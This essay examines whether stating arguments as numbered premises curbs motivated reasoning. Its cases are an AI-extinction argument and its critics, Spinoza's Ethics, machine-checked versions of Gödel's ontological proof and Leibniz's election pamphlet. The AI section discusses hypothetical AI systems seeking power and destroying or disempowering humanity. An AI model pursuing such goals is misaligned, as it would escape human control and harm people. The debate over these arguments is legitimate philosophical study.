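# Does formal presentation reduce motivated reasoning in arguments about AI risk?

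## What formal presentation and motivated reasoning are

Formal presentation means stating each of an argument's definitions, premises and inferences separately. Examples include axiomatic proofs, numbered arguments in philosophy papers, argument maps (diagrams showing which claims support which) and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that engineers use to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Writers on AI risk have borrowed from all of these, and some assign a probability to each premise and multiply the probabilities.

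Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. It is likely in debates about whether AI could end humanity, because people have careers, money and fears tied to the answer. One reason advocates favor formal presentation is the hope that writing out every step will limit the influence of such wishes. Critics answer that this format creates false certainty, meaning confidence beyond what the premises and evidence support.

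### One argument, written twice

Suppose a newspaper columnist wants to persuade readers that AI threatens human survival. The column might run like this:

> A handful of companies are racing to build machines that outthink us. Every year their machines do things experts swore were decades away, and nobody in the industry has any intention of stopping. Do we really imagine we can share a planet with minds that are smarter than us and want things we never chose? We did not consult the ants before we laid the motorway. There will be no second try, and anyone who tells you otherwise has shares to sell.

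This may well persuade a reader, but it is hard to check. The columnist uses the ants to imply that a stronger party will destroy a weaker one, and never has to state that claim. The last sentence changes the subject to the other side's motives.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, anchor their analysis of the same worry in two premises, which give this argument:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
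2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.
3. Therefore, AI systems will destroy humanity.

Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that if all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, then all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid, but its premises and conclusion are false. The AI argument is also valid, so anyone who accepts 1 and 2 has to accept 3, but its validity doesn't show whether 1 and 2 are true.

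Validity also depends on the exact wording of the premises. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne state the worry in calm prose: an AI with superhuman capacities could pursue any kind of goal, and some of those goals might require destroying humanity. Premises that use "could" and "might" support a conclusion about what might happen. A numbered version that uses "will" is much harder to defend. "Extremely powerful" must also mean the same thing in both premises. If a reader accepts premise 1 while thinking of software that beats people at office work, and premise 2 while thinking of something close to omnipotent, the conclusion doesn't follow.

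Cappelen and colleagues define "extremely powerful" systems as those with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. Their definition of destruction covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a world in which AI systems govern but people still run their private lives. Their time frame is a few thousand years.

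Because the inference is valid, the dispute is about the premises. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc repeats the argument and challenges premise 2 without disputing the logic. Cappelen and colleagues had argued that AI systems will have goals that conflict with human goals, partly because companies will train them to advance some people's welfare over that of others. Svarc replies that nation-states also pursue long-term goals, favour their own people and get into serious conflicts, and that these facts alone do not show that nation-states will destroy humanity. He wants a mechanism leading from conflict to destruction. He makes a similar objection to instrumental convergence, the thesis that power is useful for almost any goal and that intelligent agents will therefore tend to seek it. He says premise 2 needs the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, a system's best chance of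 success is to pursue power even when this destroys humanity.

In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathize with both points but keep their position. They argue that states deter one another because their strength is roughly comparable, and that humanity may have no way to deter something vastly stronger. They add that their challenges lower the probability of successfully giving AI systems safe goals but don't prove that attempts to do so will fail. This position is reasonable, but noticeably weaker than the "will" in premise 2. The two sides still disagree, but they know exactly where, which the newspaper column would not have shown them.

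If Svarc is right, that does not show that humanity is safe either. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and refuting one argument for doom does not refute the others.

### Wishes, beliefs and the need for a justification

Belief bias is judging an inference by whether its conclusion is believable, regardless of the logic. In a well-known experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. A reader shows this bias if they declare that 3 does not follow from 1 and 2 because they find AI doom absurd.

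Rejecting a premise on the same grounds is not a mistake. If an argument is valid, a person's credence in the conclusion (the probability they assign to it) cannot coherently be lower than their credence that all the premises are true. Someone who gives 3 a credence of 5% and premise 1 a credence of 90% must therefore hold that extremely powerful AI, if it arrives, has at most about a 5.6% chance of destroying humanity (0.05 / 0.9 ≈ 0.056). Whether or not they have good reasons for that figure, they now know it is what they need to justify. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, question the usual contrast between logic and belief for a related reason, which is that probabilistic theories of reasoning do not need it.

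Confirmation bias is seeking or favouring evidence for what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. A researcher who expects an AI catastrophe, and would be delighted to be wrong, may still collect the alarming examples and skip the reassuring ones.

Applying prior expectations can look just like motivated reasoning, and in the 1970s this resemblance nearly discredited the idea of motivated reasoning. Critics argued that every experiment supposed to show wishful thinking could equally show people applying their prior expectations. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, answered by describing how a wish could influence reasoning. She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. People with an accuracy goal use the memories, beliefs and rules of inference they consider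 most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use the ones most likely to produce the answer they want.

People cannot simply believe whatever they wish, and this is the part of Kunda's account that matters most for formal presentation. They try to be rational and to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it, and otherwise they often have to accept the unwelcome one. Someone who hopes to do well at university, for example, may recall past successes more readily than failures, and may construct a theory about why their type of personality thrives there. Such people do not notice that they searched only part of what they know, or that with a different wish they might have justified the opposite conclusion. They therefore keep what Kunda, borrowing a phrase from earlier psychologists,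 calls an "illusion of objectivity".

If having to write an argument as a numbered list raises the standard for a reasonable justification, motivated reasoners will be able to justify fewer of the conclusions they want. But a numbered list is also a very presentable justification, and a clever author can usually find premises for one.

Kunda reviews evidence on the related question of whether people reason better when they expect to justify themselves to others, and finds that they often do. In the experiments, such people relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes and were less overconfident about their predictions. The expectation helped only if they had it before seeing the evidence. It also worsened one error, the tendency to make less extreme predictions when given irrelevant information. If writing out premises works similarly, authors who number them after making up their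 minds should not expect much benefit. This is a guess, because people in the AI debate usually have a stake in the answer and the people in these studies did not.

### Who has a stake in the answer

The developers' stake is easier to see. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares technology executives who resist regulation and recommend that their industry regulate itself with executives in tobacco and energy, who typically played down the risks of their products. A company has a reason to doubt the danger if a real danger would require it to slow down or pay for safeguards. Some critics think developers instead have an interest in promoting the danger, because talk of all-powerful AI feeds hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that it does, and suggest that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment.

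People who warn of catastrophe also have something to lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is a loss of control severe enough to threaten human survival. They have studied the problem for two decades, according to AI Frontiers' summary of the book. If the risk were found to be slight, they would lose a public reputation and their institute would lose much of its purpose.

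None of this shows that anyone is wrong, because a person with an interest in a conclusion can still have a good argument for it. People can also argue about motives for years without examining either premise. This is a good part of the reason for numbering the premises.

### Does the form restrain bias or relocate it?

The hopeful hypothesis is that explicit steps make bias easier to notice. The logician Gottlob Frege gave the classic statement of this idea in 1879, when he introduced a symbolic notation meant to expose every presupposition that "tries to sneak in unnoticed". In *Notations in logic*, the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes treats Frege's remark as an empirical claim and defends it. A formal notation forces the reasoner to state all the premises and allows only the steps its rules permit. Its symbols also carry little everyday meaning, so they are less likely to call up old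 beliefs. In one study she cites, 32% of people spotted an invalid syllogism about roses, but 78% did when invented animals replaced the roses.

Dutilh Novaes concedes that researchers had hardly tested whether notation itself reduces bias. Her argument is also hard to apply to AI risk. A numbered argument for AI doom in English makes its author state the premises, but it still uses meaningful phrases such as "destroy humanity", so it lacks any protection that comes from replacing content with meaningless symbols.

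The opposing hypothesis is that formal presentation shifts bias into the choice of definitions, premises and numbers, while adding authority to whatever conclusion results. The legal scholar Dan Kahan gives a reason to take this seriously in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*. He writes that goals can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists are sometimes prone to motivated reasoning.

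Definitions are the easiest place to see how this could happen. Swoboda and colleagues turn a common sceptical argument into numbered steps, beginning with the premise that AI threatens human existence only where human frailty plays a part. Their counterexample is that researchers working independently might each behave sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is itself a frailty, but this saves the premise only by stretching "frailty" to cover every harm that technology could do, which makes the premise uninformative.

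When an argument is presented formally, it matters who writes the premises. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three sceptical arguments and find all of them wanting. They openly put reconstruction ahead of fidelity to any particular sceptic. One of these researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. The reconstructions may be scrupulously fair, but the sceptics did not choose the wording.

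Even an argument's starting point is a choice. Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories", each of which makes one of the two premises false: science hits a barrier, humanity bans the research, the systems' goals are harmless, or people reliably detect and disable the harmful systems. They say this puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity survives. Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), says this reverses the usual approach, which is to assume that humanity survives and ask how likely a catastrophe is.

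The starting point can then skew the risk estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four stories has a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it failed. The chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. A fifth story with the same odds would lower that to about 3%, and checking the multiplication would not reveal that it had been left out. The philosopher Leonard Dung proposed a fifth story, in which well-behaved AI systems restrain the dangerous ones, and concluded that the survival-story method yields an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that their method overestimates the risk by much.

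There is some experimental evidence that formal presentation adds authority. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees two abstracts from published papers, one about food-sharing among foragers and one about job-seekers with criminal records. To one of the two, chosen at random, he added a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation made no sense there and should have lowered the abstract's rating, but participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher on average, on a scale of 0 to 100. The advantage was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, and it disappeared among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. Eriksson did not test whether mathematical training explained this difference, and raising an abstract's rating by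 about five points is much easier than persuading someone to believe a claim about extinction.

### Author, reader and outsider

Claims about the benefits of formal presentation often fail to distinguish its effects on three different people. Every case from Spinoza onwards has to be assessed for each of them separately, because formal presentation can succeed with one and fail with another.

Setting out the steps of an argument may change what the author concludes, or how confidently. Frege hoped for this effect, but it is the hardest to observe because a finished text rarely records what its author believed beforehand. It is good evidence of the effect if an author abandons a cherished conclusion because a step fails, but not if the author produces a tidy proof of something they already believed.

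Formal presentation could also affect readers as they judge an argument. It might help them separate the logic from their feelings about the conclusion, or it might impress them, as Eriksson's equation did. Experiments can test this directly, though the participants are usually unfamiliar with the topic and have little stake in the answer.

The last is a third party who looks for errors. This person benefits from checkability, meaning how easily someone other than the author can find which step or premise fails. Svarc needed only a few pages to name the premise he rejected and the stronger claim it would need. He could have done so even if Cappelen and colleagues had been heavily biased and most readers had accepted the argument without scrutiny, but he did need time, training and a reason to look.

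## Spinoza's Ethics and the case against geometry in philosophy

Benedict de Spinoza (1632–77) was a Dutch philosopher who wrote his main work, the *Ethics*, in the form of a geometry textbook, modelled on Euclid's *Elements*. His friends published it in 1677, a few months after his death, with the subtitle "demonstrated in geometrical order". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Benedict de Spinoza* lists the components: definitions of key terms, axioms that Spinoza assumes, propositions that he derives from them, and a demonstration of each. Corollaries state further consequences. In the scholia, notes in freer prose, he comments, argues and restates what he has just demonstrated.

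By the middle of Part 1, Spinoza has argued that only one substance exists, that this substance is God, and that everything else is in God. The later parts deal with the mind, the emotions and how to live. In Part 3 of the *Ethics*, he says that hate, anger and envy follow from nature as necessarily as anything else does, and he proposes to study human actions and desires as though they were "lines, planes, and bodies". For example, he defines love as joy accompanied by the idea of an external cause, then demonstrates that people who imagine the destruction of something they love will be sad.

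### Why he chose the form

Wischik (1997) reports in *The shape of deduction in Spinoza's Ethics* that commentators all disagree about why Spinoza wrote in geometric form. The obvious answer is that he thought he was proving things. In the appendix to Part 1, he complains that people explain nature by its supposed purposes, usually ones that suit human beings. Viljanen, in *Spinoza's Geometry of Power*, quotes his claim that the truth would have stayed hidden forever if mathematics, which has nothing to do with purposes, had not shown people "another standard of truth". This is an early version of the hope that formal reasoning can restrain wishful thinking, although Spinoza expresses it in ordinary prose.

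Viljanen points out that geometry, in this passage, is the science that revealed how things are built, not a style of exposition. That fits another reading, in which the proofs follow the order of causes. Spinoza held that everything follows from God's nature as the properties of a triangle follow from its nature, so a deductive book would have the same structure as the world. On this reading, he had a reason to use the geometric form even if it did nothing to keep him or his readers honest.

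Spinoza had also used the geometrical method for teaching. In 1663 he published a geometrical version of Descartes's *Principles of Philosophy*, which grew out of lessons for a student. *Geometrical Method* (2024) notes that its subtitle is much like that of the *Ethics*. In the preface, a friend warned readers that Spinoza thought some of the book's doctrines were false. So he knew from experience that a person can write a geometrical demonstration of a conclusion they reject.

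Edwin Curley, who translated Spinoza into English, saw the geometric method as an exercise in intellectual honesty because it helps keep thinkers from hiding their assumptions. Saint-Andre (2025) reports this view sympathetically in *Step by Step* but complains that the resulting text is extremely dense.

Long (2001), in *The Rhetoric of the Geometrical Method*, makes nearly the opposite case. He argues that Spinoza designed the opening of the *Ethics* to draw in followers of Descartes by using their vocabulary while changing, without saying so, what followed from it. Descartes had used "substance" in two senses. In the strict sense, only God is a substance, because only God depends on nothing else. In a weaker sense, minds and bodies are substances too, because they depend on nothing except God. Spinoza's definition is close to the strict one, so a Cartesian could accept it before seeing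 that Spinoza would use it to argue for only one substance. Long thinks the geometrical form hides this persuasion by giving the argument an "aura of necessity". The wording is similar, but that is weak evidence of a plan, since a philosopher who had studied Descartes closely might have used his words anyway.

### Proposition 5, step by step

In Proposition 5 of Part 1, Spinoza claims that two substances cannot share an attribute. He needs this for his most important conclusion, in Proposition 14, that God is the only substance. He argues that God has every attribute, so any second substance would have to share one with God, which Proposition 5 rules out.

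The proof uses three defined terms. A substance exists in itself, and we can conceive it without the concept of anything else. An attribute is what the intellect perceives as constituting a substance's essence. People know two of them, thought and extension (taking up space). A mode is a modification of a substance, and exists in and through something else, as Spinoza thinks individual bodies do. The demonstration in the *Ethics* then goes roughly as follows:

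1. Two distinct substances must differ either in their attributes or in their modes (Proposition 4).
2. If they differ in their attributes, they do not share an attribute.
3. If they differ only in their modes, we can set the modes aside, because a substance is prior to its modes (Proposition 1). Considered truly, in themselves, the substances then do not differ at all, so they are one substance.
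4. Therefore, two substances cannot share an attribute.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz read the *Ethics* in 1678, nine years after writing his own geometrical proof about who should be king of Poland. He objected to step 2, which overlooks the case where two substances have different attributes but still share one. For example, if one substance has attributes C and D and another has C and E, they share C even though only one has D and only one has E.

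According to Long, Curley replies that Spinoza was assuming, with Descartes, that each substance has only one principal attribute. Two substances that differ in their only attribute obviously share none. This reading has textual support, because Spinoza writes of a substance "of one attribute" when he uses Proposition 5 again in Proposition 8. But Jonathan Bennett, another interpreter, saw that it causes a problem in Proposition 14, which applies Proposition 5 to God, who has infinitely many attributes. If Spinoza proved Proposition 5 only for substances with one attribute, he cannot use it there.

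Long answers that the proof contains a second, unstated argument: two substances with the same attribute would limit each other and therefore be finite, whereas a substance must be infinite. But Spinoza uses Proposition 5 to prove that every substance is infinite (Proposition 8), so Long's defence is circular unless he can show in some other way that substances are infinite. An advantage of the geometric form is that anyone can discover this circularity in a few minutes by following the cross-references.

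Step 3 also has a problem, because ignoring the only difference between two things does not make them one thing. A defender can reply that modes depend on their substances, so they cannot be what makes those substances distinct. This reply is plausible, but it assumes that something must explain why two things are distinct, and Spinoza does not include that assumption among the seven axioms of Part 1. The assumption resembles the principle of sufficient reason, that there is a cause or reason for whatever exists or fails to exist. Spinoza introduces that principle only later, in an alternative proof of Proposition 11.

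Philosophers are still working on both steps. Cortés (2023) offers a new answer to Leibniz in *Spinoza, Leibniz y el debate acerca de la posibilidad*. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) studies the principle of sufficient reason with a proof assistant, a program that checks whether each line of a proof follows from stated rules. It uses counter-models to examine whether Propositions 5 and 14 reduce to the principle. A counter-model is an imaginary universe in which certain premises are true and a proposition is false, so a single one proves that the proposition does not follow from those premises.

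### What Jarrett had to add

The philosopher Charles Jarrett translated Part 1 into modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, in an article in Synthese (1978). Wischik reproduces the system. Alongside Spinoza's seven axioms it has twelve more, numbered A8 to A19, which Spinoza never stated. Pommeret (2025), in *Preuves en déduction naturelle du livre I de l'Ethique de Spinoza*, has since written out the proofs line by line. Some of the additions look trivial, and others carry a good deal of weight:

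| Added premise | In plain English | Where the proofs use it |
|---|---|---|
| A8 | If one thing is in another, we conceive it through that other thing | The lemma that everything is a substance or a mode |
| A9 | Everything has an attribute | Propositions 8 and 14 |
| A11 | Whatever limits a substance is itself a substance | Proposition 8 |
| A13 | It is possible that God exists | Proposition 11, in Pommeret's version |
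| A18 | If one substance has more reality than another, it has more attributes | Proposition 9 |

A18 is Proposition 9, so the formal system proves that proposition by assuming it. A13 is stronger than it looks, because Spinoza also holds that God, if he exists, exists necessarily. In the modal logic Jarrett uses, those two claims together come very close to the conclusion that God exists. A9 is the kind of premise readers supply without noticing. *Spinoza's argument for substance monism* finds much the same gap in Spinoza's argument for Proposition 14, which requires that every substance have at least one attribute.

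Curley's view about honesty therefore needs qualifying. Spinoza left more axioms unstated than he stated, by Jarrett's count. But Jarrett could count them only because Spinoza had committed himself to particular definitions, axioms and derivations.

Proposition 5, surprisingly, needs none of the twelve. Jarrett translates "x is an attribute of y" as "x is an attribute, and we conceive y through x". Since we conceive a substance only through itself, its attribute must be the substance itself. Two substances that shared an attribute would both be identical to it, and so to each other. Leibniz's case cannot arise, because a substance with attributes C and D would be identical to both, which would make C identical to D.

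One drawback is that the same reasoning makes thought and extension both identical to God, and so to each other, although Spinoza insists that we conceive each independently. The proof also uses a stronger version of Spinoza's second axiom than the one he wrote. His says that if we cannot conceive a thing through another, we must conceive it through itself. Jarrett's adds the converse, which is the half the proof needs. Spinoza's definition of substance arguably supplies the converse, so Jarrett's reading is fair, but it is still an interpreter's choice.

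Bledin and Melamed, in *Spinozian Model Theory*, instead give Spinoza three kinds of identity, so that God as a thinking thing and God as an extended thing can be the same substance without being the same in every sense. Their translation keeps the attributes apart but makes the meaning of "is the same as" much more complicated. Both translations are precise, and logic alone cannot decide which of them matches what Spinoza meant. Interpreters disagreed so much that Jarrett suspected none of them could set aside the biases of their own outlook.

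Pommeret's proofs show how a formal text can help someone find a mistake. One of Jarrett's rules lets a logician infer from a statement that the statement is logically necessary. In Wischik's copy, the rule applies only if the statement depends on no premises. Pommeret prints the rule without this restriction, and read literally it makes every truth logically necessary. For example, if it is raining, the rule implies that it is logically necessary that it is raining. At line 17 of his proof that God exists, Pommeret applies the rule to a statement that still depends on the assumption that a certain thing is a god. The restricted rule forbids this. Pommeret reports that he has verified all his proofs in the proof assistant Coq, but if he gave Coq the rule as printed, it would have accepted line 17. The numbered lines make the mistake easy to locate, but there are so many lines that a reader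 can easily miss it.

### Descartes: the trouble is in the first notions

Descartes had doubts about the geometrical form decades before the *Ethics*. In his reply to the second set of objections to his *Meditations* (1641), he distinguished analysis, which shows how someone could discover a result, from synthesis, which derives it from definitions, postulates and axioms, as Euclid does. He granted that synthesis can compel even a stubborn reader, since the author can show that denying the conclusion contradicts something the reader has already accepted. But he thought it suited metaphysics less well than geometry. Almost everyone accepts the first notions of geometry because they agree with the senses. He believed those of metaphysics are just as evident in themselves but conflict with prejudices people have held since childhood, so a reader who meets them as bare axioms can easily deny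 them. He supplied a short geometrical version of his arguments because his critics had asked for one, but told readers to prefer the *Meditations*.

The history of Proposition 5 largely supports him. Descartes allowed God, minds and even a stone to count as substances, which conflicts with Spinoza's definition. A Cartesian who keeps this weaker sense of the word has no reason to accept that only one substance exists, however good the later proofs are. The same problem arises when two people read "extremely powerful" differently in an argument about AI.

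Descartes's objection is about persuasion, though, and a proof that fails to persuade can still be useful to a critic. Leibniz rejected Spinoza's conclusion and could identify an inference that he thought failed, so not all the trouble was in the first notions.

### Kant: philosophy cannot begin with definitions

In "The Discipline of Pure Reason", a chapter of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant objects that philosophy cannot have definitions, axioms or demonstrations in the mathematician's sense, because mathematicians construct their concepts. A philosopher who is asked how the sum of a triangle's angles relates to a right angle can analyse the concepts of a line, an angle and the number three for as long as he likes without learning anything new. A geometer draws a triangle, extends one side, adds a parallel line and reaches the answer.

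Mathematicians also make the concepts they define, so their definitions cannot leave anything out. Philosophers inherit concepts such as cause and substance, which are often confused, and can never be certain that an analysis is complete. Kant therefore thinks a definition in philosophy should come at the end of the work. He rules out axioms in philosophy because an axiom has to be immediately certain, and a substantive principle such as "everything that happens has a cause" needs an argument. He concludes that someone who uses the geometer's method in philosophy builds only houses of cards.

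Spinoza could answer that he is stipulating what "substance" means, as a mathematician would. He is entitled to do that, but then Proposition 14 means only that at most one thing fits his stipulation. It would not contradict someone who calls a stone a substance and means something else by the word. To refute that person, Spinoza has to claim that his definition describes what substances really are, and then Kant can ask how he knows that.

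Kant's view of mathematics has held up less well. After the discovery of non-Euclidean geometries, mathematicians came to treat axioms as starting assumptions and to study what follows from each set, whether or not the axioms are immediately certain. Philosophers can do the same. Jarrett's system, for instance, shows what readers must accept if they accept nineteen axioms and a particular translation. Kant's objection defeats the claim that the geometrical form makes metaphysics certain, but it does not count against this more modest use.

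### Nietzsche: armour for a timid man

Friedrich Nietzsche's attack in section 5 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) comes closest to the modern idea of motivated reasoning. He writes that philosophers pretend to have reached their opinions by cold, impartial logic, when they actually start from a prejudice or a wish of the heart, make it abstract, and defend it with reasons they look for afterwards. One of his examples is Spinoza, whose mathematical form he calls "hocus-pocus", a suit of armour and a mask meant to frighten off attackers. He says it betrays the timidity of a sickly recluse.

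The claim that Spinoza's reasons came after his convictions is hard to test. Long cites a 1661 letter, written sixteen years before the *Ethics* appeared, in which Spinoza already defines God as a being with infinitely many attributes. The main idea was therefore in place long before the final proofs. But Spinoza was already experimenting with geometrical proofs at the time, so we can't tell from the surviving texts whether the form shaped his convictions or only presented them. Nietzsche's remark about timidity adds nothing here, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on its author's courage.

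The evidence is mixed on whether the geometric form intimidates readers. Leibniz found his counterexample within about a year of publication. Bledin and Melamed write that many commentators have complained of shoddy construction and argued that Spinoza's logic breaks down early and often. Those readers were experts and were not intimidated, but experiments on how mathematics impresses people without mathematical training give some reason to think that non-experts would be.

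Experts may also have a motive to go easy on a difficult book. Saint-Andre quotes the philosopher Walter Kaufmann, who says of Hegel that most readers give up on an exceptionally difficult philosopher, and the few who spend years on him do not like to think that they became experts on something worthless. They are tempted to explain the text and suspend criticism. If the same is true of Spinoza, the geometrical form protects him partly because it takes so much work to follow, and readers who have done enough of that work to find his mistakes may be reluctant to look for them.

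### A proof that a machine has checked

Spinoza wrote his proofs in Latin prose, so Jarrett had to decide what each sentence meant before he could test them. Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God was much easier to test, because he wrote it in the notation of modal logic in a 1970 manuscript. The logician Dana Scott changed the argument slightly while transcribing it, and for decades philosophers treated the two versions as more or less the same.

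Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo reported in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013) that they had tested Scott's version with automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs on their own. The conclusion followed from the axioms. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) recounts that during these experiments the prover Leo-II also found that the axioms in Gödel's own version imply a contradiction. Scott's small change had kept his version consistent.

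The flaw is in the definition of an essence. Gödel's argument concerns what he calls positive properties, and the contradiction arises like this:

1. Gödel's axioms imply that something could have any given positive property, and they include the claim that necessary existence is a positive property. So something could exist necessarily.
2. Gödel defines an essence of a thing as a property that entails all of that thing's properties. He does not require the thing to have the essence itself.
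3. Take an impossible property, such as not being identical to oneself. Nothing could have it, so there could never be a counterexample to the claim that whatever has it also has some other property. In logic, this means that it entails every property.
4. By Gödel's definition, this impossible property is therefore an essence of everything.
5. Gödel says that a thing exists necessarily only if, for each of its essences, something must have that essence. Nothing can have the impossible property, so nothing could exist necessarily. This contradicts step 1.

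Scott's definition says that a thing must have its own essence, and this stops the argument at step 4. Gödel's original definition omits that clause, which makes his axioms contradictory. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, they imply both that God exists and that he does not. Leo-II, which used only the axioms and definitions it was given, found the contradiction more than forty years after Gödel wrote the manuscript. Human readers perhaps supplied the missing clause without thinking, since it is natural to assume that a thing has its own essence.

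*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) says that "a prover can answer" which axioms an argument uses and whether they are consistent. A prover can also check whether the axioms lead to modal collapse, the result that everything true is necessarily true. Scott's axioms are consistent, but they lead to modal collapse. On Bledin and Melamed's reading, Spinoza thought that nothing could have been otherwise, so he would have been content with that result. Someone who believes that they could have skipped breakfast this morning will take it as proof that one of the axioms is false. The prover cannot determine who is right, or which axiom the second person should give up. Philosophers have proposed several revised versions of the argument.

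A prover can certify that Scott's version of the argument is valid, but not that necessary existence is a positive property or that the word "positive" refers to anything definite. An atheist can accept every line of the computer's output and still reject that axiom. A believer who wants the argument to work can defend the axiom with as much motivated reasoning as before, and can now add that a computer has checked the proof. Checking removes the risk that the author reached the conclusion through an invalid step, but most of the disagreement about this argument, as about many others, was not about the validity of the steps.

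The software needs checking too. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026), a study of Gödel's argument, checked every theorem in two different proof assistants. Its author also wrote a tool to analyse the proofs, with help from an AI coding assistant. The paper reports that this tool needed several corrections during the writing, five prompted by an outside reader's reviews and another by a reader's proof. Some of the corrections changed the tool's verdicts.

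## Leibniz's proof of who should be king of Poland

The nobles of Poland-Lithuania elected their kings, and they needed a new one when John Casimir abdicated in September 1668. The leading foreign candidates were the Russian tsar or one of his sons, the French general Condé, Prince Charles of Lorraine, and a German prince, Philip William of Neuburg. Some nobles instead wanted a native candidate, known as a "Piast" after Poland's medieval royal family.

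Johann Christian von Boineburg, a German statesman, agreed to act as Philip William's envoy and supply his campaign with pamphlets. He gave the biggest job to his 22-year-old protégé, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. In the *Specimen demonstrationum politicarum* ("A Specimen of Political Demonstrations"), which is about 350 pages long, Leibniz set out to prove that the nobles should elect Philip William, using much the same method as Spinoza in the *Ethics*.

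Voisé (1967) points out in *Leibniz's Model of Political Thinking* that Leibniz began writing the proof only after he learned of Philip William's candidacy. When he began, he already believed that Philip William was the right choice, either on his own or because Boineburg had persuaded him.

### Too late for the election

Paul Ritter, who edited the political writings in Leibniz's *Sämtliche Schriften und Briefe* (1983), traced the book's history through letters in the Munich archives. Leibniz worked on it all winter, and for some months he worked day and night. Boineburg sent the manuscript to Philip William in mid-March 1669, and Philip William sent it on to Königsberg on 1 April. At the end of April his agent there expected the printer to finish in two weeks. A week later the agent warned that five weeks might not be enough, because Königsberg had only one press.

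The electoral assembly had meanwhile opened in Warsaw, and on 19 June the nobles chose Michael Wiśniowiecki, a Piast. The book cannot have left the press before the middle of June, so Ritter thinks it probably missed the election and found no readers. Philip William had sent the last few pages ahead for separate printing. Sopiński says in *Logika w służbie polityki* (2017) that Philip William's supporters circulated these pages, which got lost among the other pamphlets. Ritter never saw a printed copy. Either way, the election result isn't evidence about whether the geometrical form could have persuaded the voters.

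Leibniz also hid his identity. Polish nobles increasingly distrusted foreigners, so he wrote as "Georgius Ulicovius Lithuanus", a Lithuanian who shared his initials, and the title page gave Vilnius as the place of printing. He evidently expected his readers to care about the author as well as the argument, even though a proof should work whoever wrote it.

### From premises to Philip William

The book has sixty propositions, some with corollaries, followed by four conclusions. According to Sopiński, the propositions list the qualities an ideal king must have, and Leibniz then checks each candidate against the list. He concludes that electing Philip William would be useful, but electing the Russian candidate, Condé or the prince of Lorraine would not.

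There is no fifth conclusion about a Piast, because Leibniz rules out native candidates in Proposition LX, which requires the king to be a foreigner. He gives several proofs of it. *Leibniz über Logik und Chaos der polnischen Königswahl* reprints a number of them in German translation. One, followed through to the end of the book, goes like this:

1. A Piast is a Pole, and Poles find a Pole more agreeable than a foreigner.
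2. People are less suspicious of someone they find agreeable.
3. They do less to hinder someone they do not suspect.
4. Someone who meets less hindrance carries out his plans more easily, and is therefore more powerful.
5. So a Piast will find it easier than a foreigner to curtail the Poles' freedom.
6. Therefore, the king should be a foreigner (Proposition LX).
7. Of the foreigners, the Russian, Condé and the prince of Lorraine would not be useful choices (Conclusions I to III).
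8. Philip William would be a useful choice (Conclusion IV).

Steps 1 to 4 are plausible as rough generalisations, but if each held nine times out of ten, given the ones before it, all four would hold only about two-thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The bigger problem is between steps 5 and 6. A king who meets little resistance can also defend the country and pay its army more easily, so Leibniz needs the further premise that the danger to freedom outweighs these benefits.

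The argument also proves too much, because if popularity makes a king dangerous, the safest king is the one his subjects trust least. That would favor Condé, since a memoirist whom Sopiński quotes says some nobles hated the idea of electing him like poison. Leibniz could answer that distrust is only one consideration and that Condé fails on others, but then he would have to weigh the considerations against each other, which he doesn't do in these steps.

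Another of the proofs, which Sopiński quotes in Polish, starts from the premise that a Piast would know Polish affairs better than a foreigner. Most people would count that in his favour, but Leibniz infers that a Piast would know the Poles' faults, therefore how to harm the Poles, and therefore how to reduce their freedom. A supporter of a native king could use the same premise to prove just as neatly that a Piast would know how to govern well.

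The argument formally introduces Philip William at step 8, but Leibniz had already favoured him when deciding which qualities a king must have. Voisé reports that the last propositions also favour someone from the Jagiellonian dynasty or related to it. The dynasty had died out in the male line almost a century earlier, but Philip William was a relative. A critic who checked only whether he met the requirements would miss that Leibniz had chosen them to suit him.

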